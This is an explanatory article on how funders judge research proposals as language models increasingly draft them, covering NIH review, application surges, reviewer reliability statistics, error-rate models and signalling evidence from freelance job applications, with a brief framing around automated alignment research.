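# Judging AI-written research proposals, and what this means for automated alignment research

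## Research proposals and how AI came to write them

In a research proposal, a researcher asks for money, staff or equipment to carry out research. The proposal usually sets out a question, why the answer would matter, the methods, the people who will do the work and the cost. Governments, charities and companies choose much of the research they pay for by reading proposals. Since about 2023, language models have written a growing share of the text in them. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text how passages tend to continue, and it can draft, summarise or rewrite text on request. OpenAI brought the technology to the general public when it released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022.

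Most people who review proposals are researchers themselves, which is why the process is called peer review. They have to judge work that hasn't been done yet, based on a description by an applicant who wants funding.

### From proposal to decision

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds biomedical research, has a well-documented version of the process. An application goes first to a study section, a panel of scientists that had about 20 members in 2017, according to the archived guidance page *First-Level Peer Review*. At least three members read the application before the panel meets, and each gives it a preliminary score, according to *Scoring and Summary Statements* from NIH's neurology institute, NINDS. Scores are whole numbers from 1 (exceptional) to 9 (poor). The University of Arizona's guide for its own applicants lists five criteria that reviewers have scored separately: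 the significance of the problem, the investigators, the innovation, the approach and the environment where the work will happen. Reviewers also score overall impact.

The panel uses the preliminary scores to choose which applications to discuss. When time runs short, the others get written critiques but no overall score. Three people, each reading alone, can therefore leave an application with almost no chance before the rest of the panel has spoken, and such readers often disagree with each other.

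Applications that the panel discusses receive a final overall score. For many, NIH also calculates a percentile, which ranks the application against all the applications the same study section reviewed at its last three meetings. An advisory council must then also recommend the application. The archived page *Peer Review Process* already described this second level of review in 2008. The director of the relevant institute decides whether to fund the application.

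About half of NIH's institutes used to set a payline, a cut-off score or percentile, and fund nearly every application that met it and some that didn't. NIH (2025) dropped paylines starting with the January 2026 round. Institute directors now weigh the scores and critiques together with health priorities, the applicant's career stage, the geographic spread of funding and the budget. In August 2026 NIH (2026) confirmed the change and said it expected peer review itself to stay the same. Without a fixed cut-off, the written critiques carry more weight than they did.

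Much research is chosen less formally. A laboratory might, for example, be able to support four new projects over the next six months and have forty two-page pitches, some from its own staff and some from applicants to its fellowship. Two senior researchers read all forty over a few days, argue about ten of them and pick four. They have no study section, percentile or council. They may know some of the writers, and they can ask them what a sentence meant, which an NIH reviewer cannot do. The ratio of proposals to awards is similar to a public funder's, though. Stanford Impact Labs' *Responsible AI to Accelerate Research Funding* reports that funders sometimes receive 5, 25 or more than 100 proposals for each award. For most of those proposals, the text is nearly all the reader has to judge by.

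The in-house case is especially awkward in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems safe and faithful to what people intend. Automated alignment research is alignment research that AI systems largely carry out themselves. A laboratory that pursues it will eventually have to judge a research agenda, which is a plan for a series of connected projects with reasons why together they would solve a problem. That agenda will have come from the same kind of system whose trustworthiness is in doubt.

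### Editing, drafting and generating

"Written with AI" can mean very different things. In AI editing, a person has the idea and writes the text, and a model fixes the grammar, tightens the paragraphs or translates. In an AI-drafted proposal, the idea is still a person's, but a model writes most of the text. For example, a researcher might give the model a page of notes and the funder's instructions and get back twelve finished pages. In an AI-generated proposal, the idea also comes from the model. Real cases fall between these categories. Someone who asks a model for ten ideas, discards nine and reworks the tenth is doing something between drafting and generating, and the finished text may not show how it was produced.

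AI agents have made it easy to produce research proposals written entirely by AI. An agent is a language model that pursues a goal over many steps, searching the web, reading documents, running code and calling on other services. An agent given a researcher's publications, a funder's criteria and some past winning bids can produce ideas or whole applications, according to *Could agentic AI topple grant-funding systems?* from the Research on Research Institute (RoRI). At a seminar in June 2026, Geraint Rees of University College London said that generative AI may help a researcher polish or write a better application, whereas an agent will write it and submit it, so that "the marginal cost of producing an application falls to zero" (Times Higher Education, *New AI agents pose ‘existential threat’ to how grants are awarded*, 2026). Reading an application carefully still takes as much work as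 before. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes a similar problem, how to validate the coming wave of AI-generated ideas, as the biggest question that agents raise for science funders.

*The Rise of Large Language Models* (Qian, Wen and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much AI text grant proposals contain. It uses confidential applications, including rejected ones, that two large US research universities sent to NIH and the National Science Foundation (NSF) between 2021 and 2025, as well as the public abstracts of everything the two agencies funded. The researchers had a model rewrite abstracts from 2021 and compared the word frequencies of the two versions. From the differences, they estimated what fraction of the sentences in later abstracts a model had modified. The fraction was flat until late 2022 and rose steeply from 2023. Individual grants from 2023 onwards fell into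 two clusters, one near zero and another at roughly 10–15% of sentences, so some applicants hardly use these tools while others use them substantially. Because the method detects only wording, it cannot distinguish an AI-drafted abstract from an AI-generated one, and it would probably register heavy editing as well.

### More applications, and fewer weak ones

The broadest figures on application numbers come from a 2026 Comment in *Nature* by Rees and James Wilsdon, RoRI's executive director. They gathered data on hundreds of thousands of applications to 12 funders in six countries and the European Union. Applications rose by 17% between 2022 and 2024, and by 57% between 2022 and 2025. If both figures cover the same funders, applications rose by about a third in 2025 alone. Growth since 2022 ranged from 14% for the British Academy's postdoctoral fellowships to 142% for the EU's Marie Skłodowska-Curie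 Actions (MSCA) fellowships, which pay researchers with a doctorate to work abroad.

Times Higher Education's *Research funders 'flooded with AI-assisted applications'* (2026) quotes Rees and Wilsdon as writing that nobody can yet pinpoint whether or how AI use is behind the changes in volume and quality. Wilsdon went further in RoRI's summary, calling it likely that generative AI accounts for a significant portion of the rise. The more cautious statement seems more reliable, at least for the most dramatic number.

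| MSCA fellowship call | Applications | Share funded |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 8,356 | about 14% |
| 2022 | 7,044 | 17.5% |
| 2024 | 10,360 | 16.4% |
| 2025 | 17,066 | 9.6% |
| 2026 | 21,627 | about 7% (expected) |

The 142% increase is measured from the 2022 call to the 2025 call, and 2022 was a low year. The EU had just begun restricting resubmission by applicants who scored below 70% in the previous call, according to the Cypriot organisation EOC (2022). Applications roughly doubled between 2021 and 2025. Most of the growth came in 2025, when around half of applicants were living outside the EU, according to the European Commission's *MSCA Postdoctoral Fellowships 2025 receives record number of 17,066 proposals* (2025). Science|Business' *Success rates for Marie Skłodowska-Curie Actions are set to dip below 10%* gives a likely explanation: the EU had been advertising the scheme abroad while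 the United States was cutting science funding and tightening immigration.

Other large increases have local explanations too. The Brussels Times' *EU research grant applications surge 60% amid €594m funding limit* (2026) reports that applications for the European Research Council's Starting Grants, which go to early-career researchers, rose 60.4% to 7,710 in the call that closed in October 2026. But that call also raised the eligibility limit from seven to ten years after the doctorate, according to Innovayt's *ERC 2027 Work Programme*. In Britain, applications to the main public funder, UK Research and Innovation, grew by more than 80% over seven years while the number of grants halved, according to Chemistry World's *UKRI opens up grant proposal data to explore using AI*. That period began well before ChatGPT, and falling success rates give people a reason to apply more often with or without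 AI.

Still, a recruitment drive in Brussels does not explain growth at funders in Australia, Canada and China, whereas proposals becoming easier to write could contribute to growth everywhere. AI probably accounts for some of the growth, but nobody has measured how much.

According to Times Higher Education's report on the *Nature* analysis, 20% of applications fell short of the quality threshold in 2018 and only 5% in 2025. The report does not name a scheme, but these figures almost certainly cover only the MSCA fellowships, not all 12 funders. *When AI turns grant evaluation into a lottery* (Bulla and Mikula, 2026) gives about the same figures for those fellowships, where the threshold is 70 points out of 100. The official count for 2025 is close to this, with exactly 1,000 of the 16,836 applications that experts evaluated, or 5.9%, missing the threshold, according to *Auswertung des Bewerbungsaufrufs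 HE-MSCA-Postdoctoral Fellowships (PF)-2025*, an analysis by NKS MSC, the scheme's German advice office.

The social scientist Kevin Munger, discussing Bulla and Mikula's data, notes that scores followed a very consistent pattern from 2018 to 2024 and then jumped in 2025. In *Jubilee for Dysfunctional Institutions*, he takes this as proof that the system broke that year. Some arithmetic suggests that the new applicants from abroad, even if they were stronger, don't fully explain the jump. If about 20% of the 10,360 applications in 2024 fell below the threshold, about 2,070 were weak. Even if all 6,706 additional applications in 2025 had been good, the weak share would have dropped only to about 12%. The actual share was half that. The number of weak applications fell by around a thousand while the total rose by two thirds, so either the weaker applicants got better at writing proposals or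 the reviewers marked more generously.

AI drafting would explain better proposals. More generous marking could have come from a change in the evaluation itself. The European Commission's *MSCA Postdoctoral Fellowships 2026 receives record number of 21,627 applications* (2026) mentions in passing that the EU introduced a new format for its evaluation reports with the 2025 call. We don't know whether the new format changed how experts scored, but it arrived in the same year as the jump, so anyone who attributes the whole jump to ChatGPT has to rule it out.

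Whatever the cause, the threshold now plays almost no part in deciding who wins. To win a European Fellowship, the larger of the scheme's two strands, an applicant in 2025 needed at least 95.0 points in economics and 97.0 in physics or mathematics, with the other fields in between. Competition explains part of this, because when the share of winners falls from 16.4% to 9.6%, the cut-off rises even if nobody's score changes. But reviewers were choosing among thousands of applications they had already marked as very good, and half a point could decide a career move. When all proposals are well written, the visible differences between them narrow, which Rees and Wilsdon call quality compression. Rees describes the weakest proposals improving while the best stay as good as before. The two propose giving less weight to the proposal and more to the researcher's record.

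### Who wrote it, and is it worth doing?

Arguments about AI in grant writing tend to confuse who or what wrote the proposal with whether the research is worth doing. NIH's rule of July 2025, under which an application that AI has substantially developed does not count as the applicant's original work, is about authorship. A reviewer's score is supposed to be about the research. Authorship does not determine whether the research is good. A biologist can propose a hopeless experiment without using AI, a chemist who writes English badly can use a model to describe a brilliant one fluently, and an AI-generated idea might also be good.

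Qian and colleagues compared abstracts by the same investigator and found that those with more AI text were closer in content to what the agency had funded the year before. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of AI involvement was associated with a drop in distinctiveness of about 5 percentile points among NSF awards and about 4 among NIH awards. Wording alone does not seem to explain the drop, since the 2021 abstracts' measured distinctiveness was almost unchanged after a model rewrote them. At NIH, the same increase in AI involvement was associated with a chance of funding about 4 percentage points higher, but Qian and colleagues found no such link at NSF. These are small correlations, so knowing exactly how much of a proposal a model had written would give a funder only a faint hint about how conventional the project was, and the funder would still need to judge whether it was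 worth funding.

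## Measuring how far reviewers agree

A proposal's score depends on more than the proposal. Some reviewers mark harshly. Others have a soft spot for a method, or misread a page, or would have given a different number on another day. Inter-rater reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between proposals:

r = (variance between proposals) / (total variance of the scores)

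Variance, the usual measure of spread, is the average squared distance from the mean. If r is 1, everyone who reviews a proposal gives it the same score. If r is 0, a score gives no information about which proposal the reviewer was reading. *When zero may not be zero* (Erosheva, Martinková and Lee, 2021) explains that r also equals the correlation between the scores that two independent reviewers give to the same proposals.

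Funders usually average several reviewers, which helps because individual quirks partly cancel out. With k independent reviewers, the variance between proposals stays as it was and the rest shrinks to 1/k of its size. The reliability of the average, R, is then

R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Under the Spearman–Brown formula, each extra reviewer adds less reliability than the one before. If the correlation between two reviewers' scores is 0.2, averaging two scores gives a reliability of 0.33 and averaging four gives 0.5, but reaching 0.75 takes twelve. The formula also assumes that reviewers score independently, so two who discussed a proposal beforehand count for fewer than two independent reviewers.

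### From 0.08 to zero

Forscher, Cox and colleagues (2019), in *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations*, measured the reliability of reviews for the R01, NIH's standard research grant. They recruited 412 scientists, each of whom reviewed three of 48 real proposals using NIH's criteria and its 1-to-9 scale. About 26 people scored each proposal, far more than any real panel would assign, which let the researchers separate variation between proposals from variation between reviewers. Very little of the variation in scores came from the proposals. Some came from reviewers who were generally harsh or lenient. Most came from individual reviewers' reactions to particular proposals, which nobody could have predicted from the reviewer's other scores or the proposal's other reviews.

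For the overall impact score, which counts most in NIH's decisions, Forscher and colleagues estimate that three reviewers together have a reliability of 0.2. Solving 0.2 = 3r / (1 + 2r) gives r ≈ 0.077, or about 0.08 for one reviewer. Putting that back into the formula with twelve reviewers gives

R = (12 × 0.077) / (1 + 11 × 0.077) ≈ 0.5

It takes 12 reviewers to reach a reliability of 0.5, which Forscher and colleagues consider a reasonable minimum for any process that selects grants. It would take 17 just to rank proposals that reliably on the significance of the research, which is arguably what a funder most wants to know.

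Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) found even less agreement in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*. They had 43 reviewers assess 25 NIH applications and found no agreement, with an estimated reliability of zero. The outcome seemed to depend more on who reviewed an application than on the research it proposed. However, in Hamilton's *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great* (2018), one of the researchers says that each reviewer was consistent, but that reviewers differed in how they turned a given number of weaknesses into a score.

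### Why strong proposals drive the estimate down

All 25 of those applications had won funding at the first or second attempt. All 48 in Forscher and colleagues' experiment had too, although for half of them reviewers saw an earlier version that NIH had turned down. When a sample contains few weak proposals, the variance between proposals is small. Reviewers still disagree about each proposal as much as they would in a more varied sample, so r is lower even if they are just as competent.

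To find out how much this matters, Erosheva and colleagues analysed the preliminary scores of 2,076 R01 applications covering the full range NIH receives. Reliability was 0.34 for a single reviewer and 0.61 for three, the latter about three times Forscher and colleagues' figure. They then removed the weaker applications step by step. When they kept less than the top 69%, the estimated reliability was exactly zero. A smaller set of 72 applications to another biomedical programme gave nearly the same results.

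The estimate is exactly zero partly because the usual statistical method returns zero whenever the average scores of different proposals vary less than expected from the disagreement among reviewers. With two or three reviewers per proposal, that can happen even when reviewers do agree somewhat. In the 2018 experiment, the 95% confidence interval around the zero ran up to 0.14.

But Erosheva and colleagues' test probably overstates the effect. They selected the strongest applications using the same scores whose agreement they then measured, which reduces the spread in scores more than selecting by true quality would. In the two experiments, other reviewers had made the selection. Real NIH reviewers also know who the applicants are, whereas Forscher and colleagues replaced the names with invented ones. Shared knowledge of reputations may raise agreement in the real scores.

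Other funders mostly fall between these extremes. *A multilevel cross-classified modelling approach to peer review of grant proposals* (Jayasinghe, Marsh and Bond, 2003) analysed about 10,000 ratings for the Australian Research Council, which funds university research in most fields. The reliability of a single assessor was 0.21 in the social sciences and humanities and 0.19 in science. The largest recent study, *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026), collected 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders and found reliabilities between 0.18 and 0.29. Where a source doesn't give the reliability of three reviewers or the number of reviewers needed to reach 0.5, the figure in the table comes from the Spearman–Brown formula.

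| Source | Proposals | One reviewer | Average of three | Reviewers needed for 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pier and colleagues (2018) | 25 at NIH, all eventually funded | 0 | 0 | no number is enough |
| Forscher and colleagues | 48 at NIH, all eventually funded | about 0.08 | 0.2 | 12 |
| Jayasinghe and colleagues (2003) | 2,331 in Australia | 0.19–0.21 | 0.41–0.44 | 4–5 |
| Hesselberg and colleagues | 24,690 in Norway | 0.18–0.29 | 0.40–0.55 | 3–5 |
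| Erosheva and colleagues | 2,076 at NIH, full range | 0.34 | 0.61 | 2 |

It is therefore reasonable to assume a reliability of about 0.2 to 0.35 for a single reader scoring a typical set of proposals. This estimate comes from established sciences, and alignment researchers may agree less.

The Norwegian data give little support for the idea that better reviewers would solve the problem. Stable differences between reviewers accounted for only 3.1% of the variance in disagreement, and Hesselberg and colleagues calculate that correcting every score for its reviewer's harshness would reduce disagreement by about 1.5%. They had expected specialists to agree more than general panel members, but specialists disagreed about 15% more, perhaps because they see more to argue about. Reviewers responsible for an in-depth review disagreed about 6% less. Adding reviewers helps more than any of these, but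 reaching a reliability of 0.75, a common threshold for "good", would take 8 to 14 reviewers per application at these funders.

Erosheva and colleagues warn against treating a reliability estimate of zero from a sample of strong proposals as proof that peer review is arbitrary. They are right about the process as a whole, since reviewers can evidently tell good applications from bad ones. But for a funder that can afford one application in ten, the hard decisions are among strong proposals, where reliability is lowest. Hesselberg and colleagues argue that if a plausible change of reviewers would probably have reversed a decision, the process is unreliable, whether the cause is a narrow range of quality, legitimate differences of opinion or noise. That seems correct to me as a description of what the applicant experiences and what the funder gets for its money.

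Individual decisions show the same pattern. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, pairs of reviewers agreed on whether an application scored well enough to fund for 81–82% of the poorer applications, but for only 33–35% of the top-scoring ones. Part of that gap arises because the fundable band of scores was narrow, so a small difference was enough to put two reviewers on opposite sides of the line. Still, if AI drafting makes weak proposals look stronger, more proposals will fall in the range where reviewers agree least.

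### What a panel meeting changes

Many funders try to resolve disagreement by having reviewers meet. *Your comments are meaner than your score* (Pier, Raclaw and colleagues, 2017) tested the effect of such meetings using four mock NIH panels, with 42 experienced reviewers in total. The panels drew on the same pool of 25 cancer-research applications. On each panel, three reviewers read and scored each of its applications alone. The panel then discussed the better-scoring half, as a real study section would. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

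Average agreement within a panel rose from 0.09 before the meetings to 0.67 after discussion, when every member scored. Agreement between panels fell from 0.23 to −0.05, because the members of each panel had converged on a score that differed from the other panels' scores. One application received final scores of 20, 29 and 50 from three panels, on a scale where 10 is best and 90 is worst. The fourth panel dropped it without discussion.

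Video recordings show part of how this happens. NIH's scale gives each number an adjective but leaves reviewers to decide what separates "exceptional" from "outstanding", so panel members work that out by explaining their own scores and challenging each other's. In one panel, three reviewers had each given an application a 4. The chair said that their concerns were serious and that 4 was a very high score. One reviewer moved to 5, which is a worse score on this scale, and the other two followed immediately. Another panel's reviewers gave the same application an average of 3.

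The evidence that panels diverge is weak. It comes from the 12 applications that at least two panels discussed, and the increase in spread just missed statistical significance (p = 0.051). Those were also the stronger applications, on which agreement is hardest to reach. The evidence that discussion doesn't improve reliability is somewhat better. Pier and colleagues cite a Finnish experiment in which two panels reviewed the same 65 applications, and discussion didn't make the reviewers' evaluations more reliable either.

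Discussion may also change fewer decisions than these examples suggest. *Grant reviewer perceptions of the quality, effectiveness, and influence of panel discussion* cites studies in which it moved only 10–13% of proposals across the funding line. Some funders also report little disagreement even before discussion. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, which examined predecessors of the EU fellowships whose applications have since surged, found very high agreement among experts both before and after they met.

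High agreement of that kind can coexist with low reliability, though. Reviewers at the Foundation Dam, one of the four Norwegian funders, differed from an application's average score by only about half a point on a seven-point scale, the least disagreement of the four. But the foundation also had the lowest reliability, 0.18 for a single review, because its applications all received similar scores. The differences between applications were little larger than the disagreement between reviewers.

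A laboratory with two senior researchers and forty pitches should have both score every pitch before they discuss them, and should keep those scores. Discussion may turn up a flaw that one of them missed, but nobody can tell from an agreed score how far apart the two researchers started.

### From reliability to wrong choices

A reliability of 0.6 is hard to interpret on its own. Bartoš and Martinková (2022), in *Assessing quality of selection procedures*, convert reliability into the share of awards that go to the wrong proposals. They assume that a proposal's average score equals its true quality plus random error, and that both quality and error follow a bell curve. The correlation between average score and true quality is then √R, where R is the reliability.

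Suppose the funder can support a share p of the proposals. It funds the top p by score, but would like to fund the top p by quality. The model gives the probability that a proposal belongs to both groups, and from that

share of awards that are mistaken = 1 − (probability of belonging to both groups) / p

Nothing else about the process enters the calculation. A funder that knows its reliability and its funding rate can look up its error rate.

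Bartoš and Martinková calculate this for the NIH applications that Erosheva and colleagues studied. One reviewer has a reliability of 0.34, an application has 2.79 reviewers on average, and NIH funds 18% of applications. The Spearman–Brown formula gives a combined reliability of R ≈ 0.59, so scores correlate with true quality at about 0.77. At that level, about 40% of the awards still go to applications outside the true top 18%. Out of 1,000 applications, NIH would fund 180, and about 70 of those would be mistakes, displacing about 70 applications that belonged in the top 180. Choosing 180 at random would produce about 148 mistakes, so the reviews do improve selection.

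Across the funders that Bartoš and Martinková examined, the estimated error rate ranged from 18%, where about half of the proposals were funded, to 75%, where only 5% were funded and two reviewers with poor agreement assessed them. Most of the difference between funders came from their funding rates. When funding rates fall, as they have in Europe, the share of mistaken awards rises even if reviewers are just as careful.

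In most of these mistakes, the proposal that wrongly wins is almost as good as the one that wrongly loses, so the loss to science is smaller than "40% wrong" suggests. But 40% is a lower bound, because it comes from a model in which reviewers' errors are random and the average of enough reviewers would be exactly right. If reviewers share a bias, averaging won't remove it and the true error rate is higher.

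### Agreeing and being right

Reviewers can agree and still share a blind spot, so agreement doesn't establish validity, which is how well scores track the real merit of the research. Reviewers who all ranked proposals by length, for example, would agree perfectly without assessing the science. Low reliability does limit validity, because scores that are mostly noise can't track merit well. In the standard model, the correlation between average score and true merit cannot exceed √R, which is about 0.45 for the three reviewers in Forscher and colleagues' experiment and 0.78 for three reviewers across NIH's full range of applications.

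Validity is much harder to measure. There is no agreed measure of merit, and a funder rarely learns what a rejected project would have produced. Researchers usually rely on the publications and citations of funded projects. Li and Agha did this in 2015 for more than 130,000 R01 grants NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. They compared grants in the same field and year whose investigators had similar publication records, earlier grants and institutions. A score one standard deviation worse, about ten percentile points, was associated with 15% fewer citations, 7% fewer publications and 14% fewer follow-on patents. Reviewers apparently learned something from the applications that wasn't in the applicants' CVs.

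Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalysed the same data and reached a more pessimistic conclusion. Because many of the grants had scores too poor to win funding today, they kept only the 102,740 at the 20th percentile or better. Within that group, the percentile accounted for about 1% of the variance in productivity. Given a more productive grant and a less productive one, the more productive grant would have the better score about 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Grants at the 2nd percentile or better did attract more citations, but scores between the 3rd and the 20th distinguished very little. Of the 1,987 grants with a percentile score of zero, the best possible, 334 produced no citations. In an early argument for a partial lottery, Fang and colleagues suggest that reviewers could identify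 the top fifth, and the agency could then choose among them at random or according to its priorities.

The two analyses are more compatible than their conclusions suggest. The average grant in Li and Agha's data drew 291 citations, with a standard deviation of 574, so a 15% difference in the average is small compared with the variation between grants. That difference is still worth having for an agency that awards thousands of grants, but the scores give almost no help to two people choosing between two good proposals. Both analyses also suggest that reviewers have some ability to identify the very best applications. But citations are an imperfect measure of merit, and people wrote all of these applications long before language models could draft them. If reviewers were partly responding to clear thinking that showed in the writing, the link between scores and results may be weaker now.

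Reviewers agree most about the person who will do the work. In Forscher and colleagues' experiment, ratings of the investigator were the only ones that would need fewer than ten reviewers to reach a reliability of 0.5. With three reviewers, their reliability was 0.29 to 0.35, depending on whether differences in reviewers' harshness count as error. Jayasinghe, Marsh and Bond (2006), in *A new reader trial approach to peer review in funding research grants*, found the same ordering in Australia, where reliability was 0.57 for ratings of the researcher and 0.48 for ratings of the project. They also had a few readers review all the proposals in psychology and education. Reliability rose to 0.88 for the researcher and 0.64 for the project, so having the same people read every proposal seems to help with both.

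Forscher and colleagues suggest that reviewers agree more about investigators because they can count publications and past grants, which is plausible but untested. Two people who count the same list will get about the same number. That makes the judgement reliable, but a well-published researcher can still propose a dull study. A funder that relies on the count will also tend to give money to people who already have it, and to reward those who produce many papers and applications over those who do better work.

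Rees and Wilsdon suggest that funders give less weight to the proposal and more to the researcher's record. This would probably make reviewers agree more, but Li and Agha's results suggest that scores would then predict citations less well. Before Li and Agha accounted for investigators' publication histories, a score one standard deviation worse went with about 20% fewer citations, and afterwards with about 15% fewer. Roughly three quarters of the scores' predictive power therefore came from information that wasn't in the publication record, and a funder that judged by the record alone would lose it.

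## Working out what good writing still tells a funder

Besides the applicant's publication record, reviewers presumably used to learn from the idea in a proposal, and they may also have learned from the writing. A clear, well-informed proposal that fit the funder's call used to take a lot of work, so producing one showed some knowledge and some commitment. Language models can now supply much of the clarity, so funders need to know which of those inferences still hold.

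### Why effort used to show

In 1973 the economist Michael Spence explained how an action can reveal something about a person even if the action itself is worthless to the observer. A costly signal is a sign of ability that is informative because it is harder for less able people to produce. The difficulty has to differ enough between people that only the able find the signal worth sending.

Suppose a convincing proposal is worth up to 50 hours of work to an applicant. A researcher who knows the field can write one in 20 hours, while someone who doesn't would need 80 because of the extra reading and correcting. Only the first person will write one, so a reviewer who sees a convincing proposal can infer that its author knows the field. Now suppose a language model cuts these times to 2 hours and 8 hours. The expert is still four times as fast, but both people now find the proposal worth writing,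 so the reviewer can no longer tell them apart by whether it is convincing.

Good writing in a proposal could reflect the time someone spent on this particular call, their command of the subject, or just that they grew up speaking English. Fourie points out in *Writing Is Not Thinking* that, for researchers who write in a second language, the difficulty of English is unrelated to the quality of their evidence. A funder loses little if AI removes these differences in fluency, but it would be more serious if the funder could no longer see applicants' effort and knowledge in their writing.

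### Job applications on Freelancer.com

The most direct measurements of this loss come from short job applications. On Freelancer.com, employers post small digital tasks, and freelancers reply with a price and a few paragraphs. According to the Tuck School of Business's *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*, employers get around 60 applications within minutes, so anything that helps sort them is valuable.

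In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied 2.7 million applications to about 61,000 coding jobs posted between January 2021 and July 2024. They had a language model grade more than half of the applications, mainly on whether the writer had read the job description and tailored the reply to it. Near-copies of the same worker's other applications got no marks for tailoring. The platform's click data showed how long each worker took to apply after opening the job post.

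Before ChatGPT, tailoring worked much as Spence's theory predicts. The same worker wrote a better-tailored application when she spent longer on it, and among workers who got the job, those who had spent longer were more likely to finish it with a five-star rating. Employers were willing to pay for better tailoring. An application one standard deviation better tailored had the same advantage as one with a bid $25.67 lower, on jobs where bids ranged from $30 to $250. Workers spent about a minute and a half on each application on average, which is very little by academic standards.

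In April 2023 the platform introduced a button that writes the application. By spring 2024 a one-standard-deviation increase in tailoring was worth only $14.85, and tailoring no longer predicted whether the job would go well. The time a worker spent on the application still predicted this. But among applications written with the button, those that took longer scored lower on tailoring, so employers could no longer see effort in the text.

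The applications varied more in how well they were tailored than they had before. The standard deviation of the tailoring scores rose from 2.96 to 4.63 on an 18-point scale. Some of that increase presumably came from mixing people who used AI with people who didn't, but even among applications written with the button it was 3.62. Employers could still tell a tailored application from a generic one, but the difference no longer helped them much in choosing a worker.

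Galdin and Silbert then fitted a model of the market to data from before ChatGPT and simulated what would happen if written applications carried no information. In the simulation, employers hired workers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often and workers in the bottom fifth 14% more often. This is an extreme case, since tailoring kept more than half its value in 2024. The simulated employers lost almost nothing overall, because freelancers competed harder on price and average wages fell by 5%. A research funder would not get this discount, since a weak project usually costs about as much as a strong one.

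Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the same button using a simpler measure of tailoring, the overlap in distinctive words between the application and the job post. They had 5 million applications for over 100,000 jobs in web programming and internet marketing. After the launch, the correlation between tailoring and getting a callback fell by 51%, and the correlation between tailoring and getting an offer fell by 79%. Freelancers used the button for only 17% of applications. OpenAI had released GPT-4 a month before the launch, so the button probably doesn't explain the whole fall.

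The weakest writers gained most from the button, and tailoring improved 27% less among the best writers. Employers began to rely slightly more on workers' past reviews, and the correlation between reviews and callbacks rose by 5%. Cui and colleagues warn that this could favour established workers over newcomers. Funders that rely on publication records could likewise favour established researchers.

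Most workers who used the button sent the AI draft almost unchanged. But when the same worker spent one standard deviation longer editing, the chance of an offer was 0.31 percentage points higher, about half the average offer rate for AI-assisted applications. Perhaps employers noticed something in the edited letters that word overlap doesn't measure. Or perhaps workers edited more carefully when a job suited them, in which case the editing itself may have had little effect on offers.

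These results probably overstate the problem for research funders. A 90-word application has room for little besides signs of effort, whereas a twelve-page proposal also contains a research design and often preliminary results, which reviewers can check. This protects funders only to the extent that reviewers check them.

### When AI makes expertise easier to see

AI doesn't have to make applicants harder to judge. Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2026), in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, model the quality of a written pitch, s, as follows (in slightly simplified notation):

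s = a + e + G·b + ε

Here a is the effort the writer puts in, e is the writer's expertise, b is the boost that AI would give to this writer's pitch, and ε is chance. G is 1 if AI is available and 0 if it isn't. The evaluator sees only s and wants to know e. Let C be the covariance between e and b, which is positive if experts gain more from AI than novices do and negative if they gain less. AI then makes evaluators more accurate on average if and only if

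C < c₁ or C > c₂, where c₁ is negative and c₂ is positive.

AI helps the evaluator only if experts gain much more from it than novices, or much less. Between these extremes, it adds variation in pitch quality that has too little to do with expertise, so the evaluator becomes less accurate. For experts to gain much less, AI would have to help novices so much that a brilliant pitch became a sign of a weak applicant, which Cowgill and colleagues think is unlikely in practice.

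A numerical example shows how much more experts have to gain. In the model, everyone ends up choosing the same effort, so effort doesn't affect comparisons between writers. If expertise, boost and chance each have a variance of 1, the squared correlation between pitch quality and expertise is 0.5 without AI. With AI it is

(1 + C)² / (3 + 2C)

If the boost is unrelated to expertise, C is 0 and the squared correlation drops to 0.33. It returns to 0.5 when C is about 0.37 and reaches 0.70 when C is 0.8. So a slightly larger boost for experts than for novices isn't enough to restore the correlation to its level before AI. At C = 0, the pitches also vary more than before AI, with a variance of 3 instead of 2, even though evaluators learn less from them, which matches what Galdin and Silbert observed.

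To estimate C, Cowgill and colleagues ran experiments in 2023 with 343 writers and 801 evaluators with hiring or investing experience. Each writer pitched for jobs or start-up funding in one industry they knew and one they didn't, first without ChatGPT and then with it. The evaluators estimated how likely each writer was to have real experience in the industry. Writers' use of ChatGPT increased the evaluators' errors by 4–9%, depending on the measure.

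The effect is modest and doesn't appear on every measure. The average squared error went from 0.30 to 0.31, a change too small to distinguish from zero. Evaluators weren't learning much from the pitches even without ChatGPT, when they rated experts' pitches only 0.18 points higher than novices' on a five-point scale. With ChatGPT, the gap was 0.13. Evaluators also knew which pitches ChatGPT had helped with, which a funder's reviewers usually don't know.

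The estimate of C was slightly negative, at −0.012 (p = 0.072), so novices seem to have gained a little more than experts. But among writers from non-English-speaking countries, experts gained more, and ChatGPT made the evaluators more accurate. Cowgill and colleagues suggest that someone who has spent years in an industry knows its English terms, even if their general English is weak, and so can steer the model better than a novice. Many applicants for research funding are in the same position, and AI may help reviewers see expertise that poor English used to hide.

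How much a funder learns from a proposal also depends on what the applicant is asked to write. Cowgill said in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, a podcast episode named after the paper, that novices tend to gain more from AI when too many people can already score near the maximum on a test, because experts then have little room to improve. By this reasoning, a funder that asks for a general statement of why a problem matters will learn little, because a model can write a good one for anybody. A harder question, on which an expert with AI can do far better than a novice with AI, might separate experts from novices more clearly than it did before AI.

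### Complex prose in scientific papers

In AI-assisted scientific papers, more complex writing now goes with lower apparent quality. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, collected 2.1 million preprints, which are papers posted online before or without peer review. They identified AI-assisted papers from the words in their abstracts and measured complexity by the length of sentences and words. Papers with more complex writing were more likely to be published in a peer-reviewed journal or conference if they showed no signs of AI use, but less likely if they were AI-assisted.

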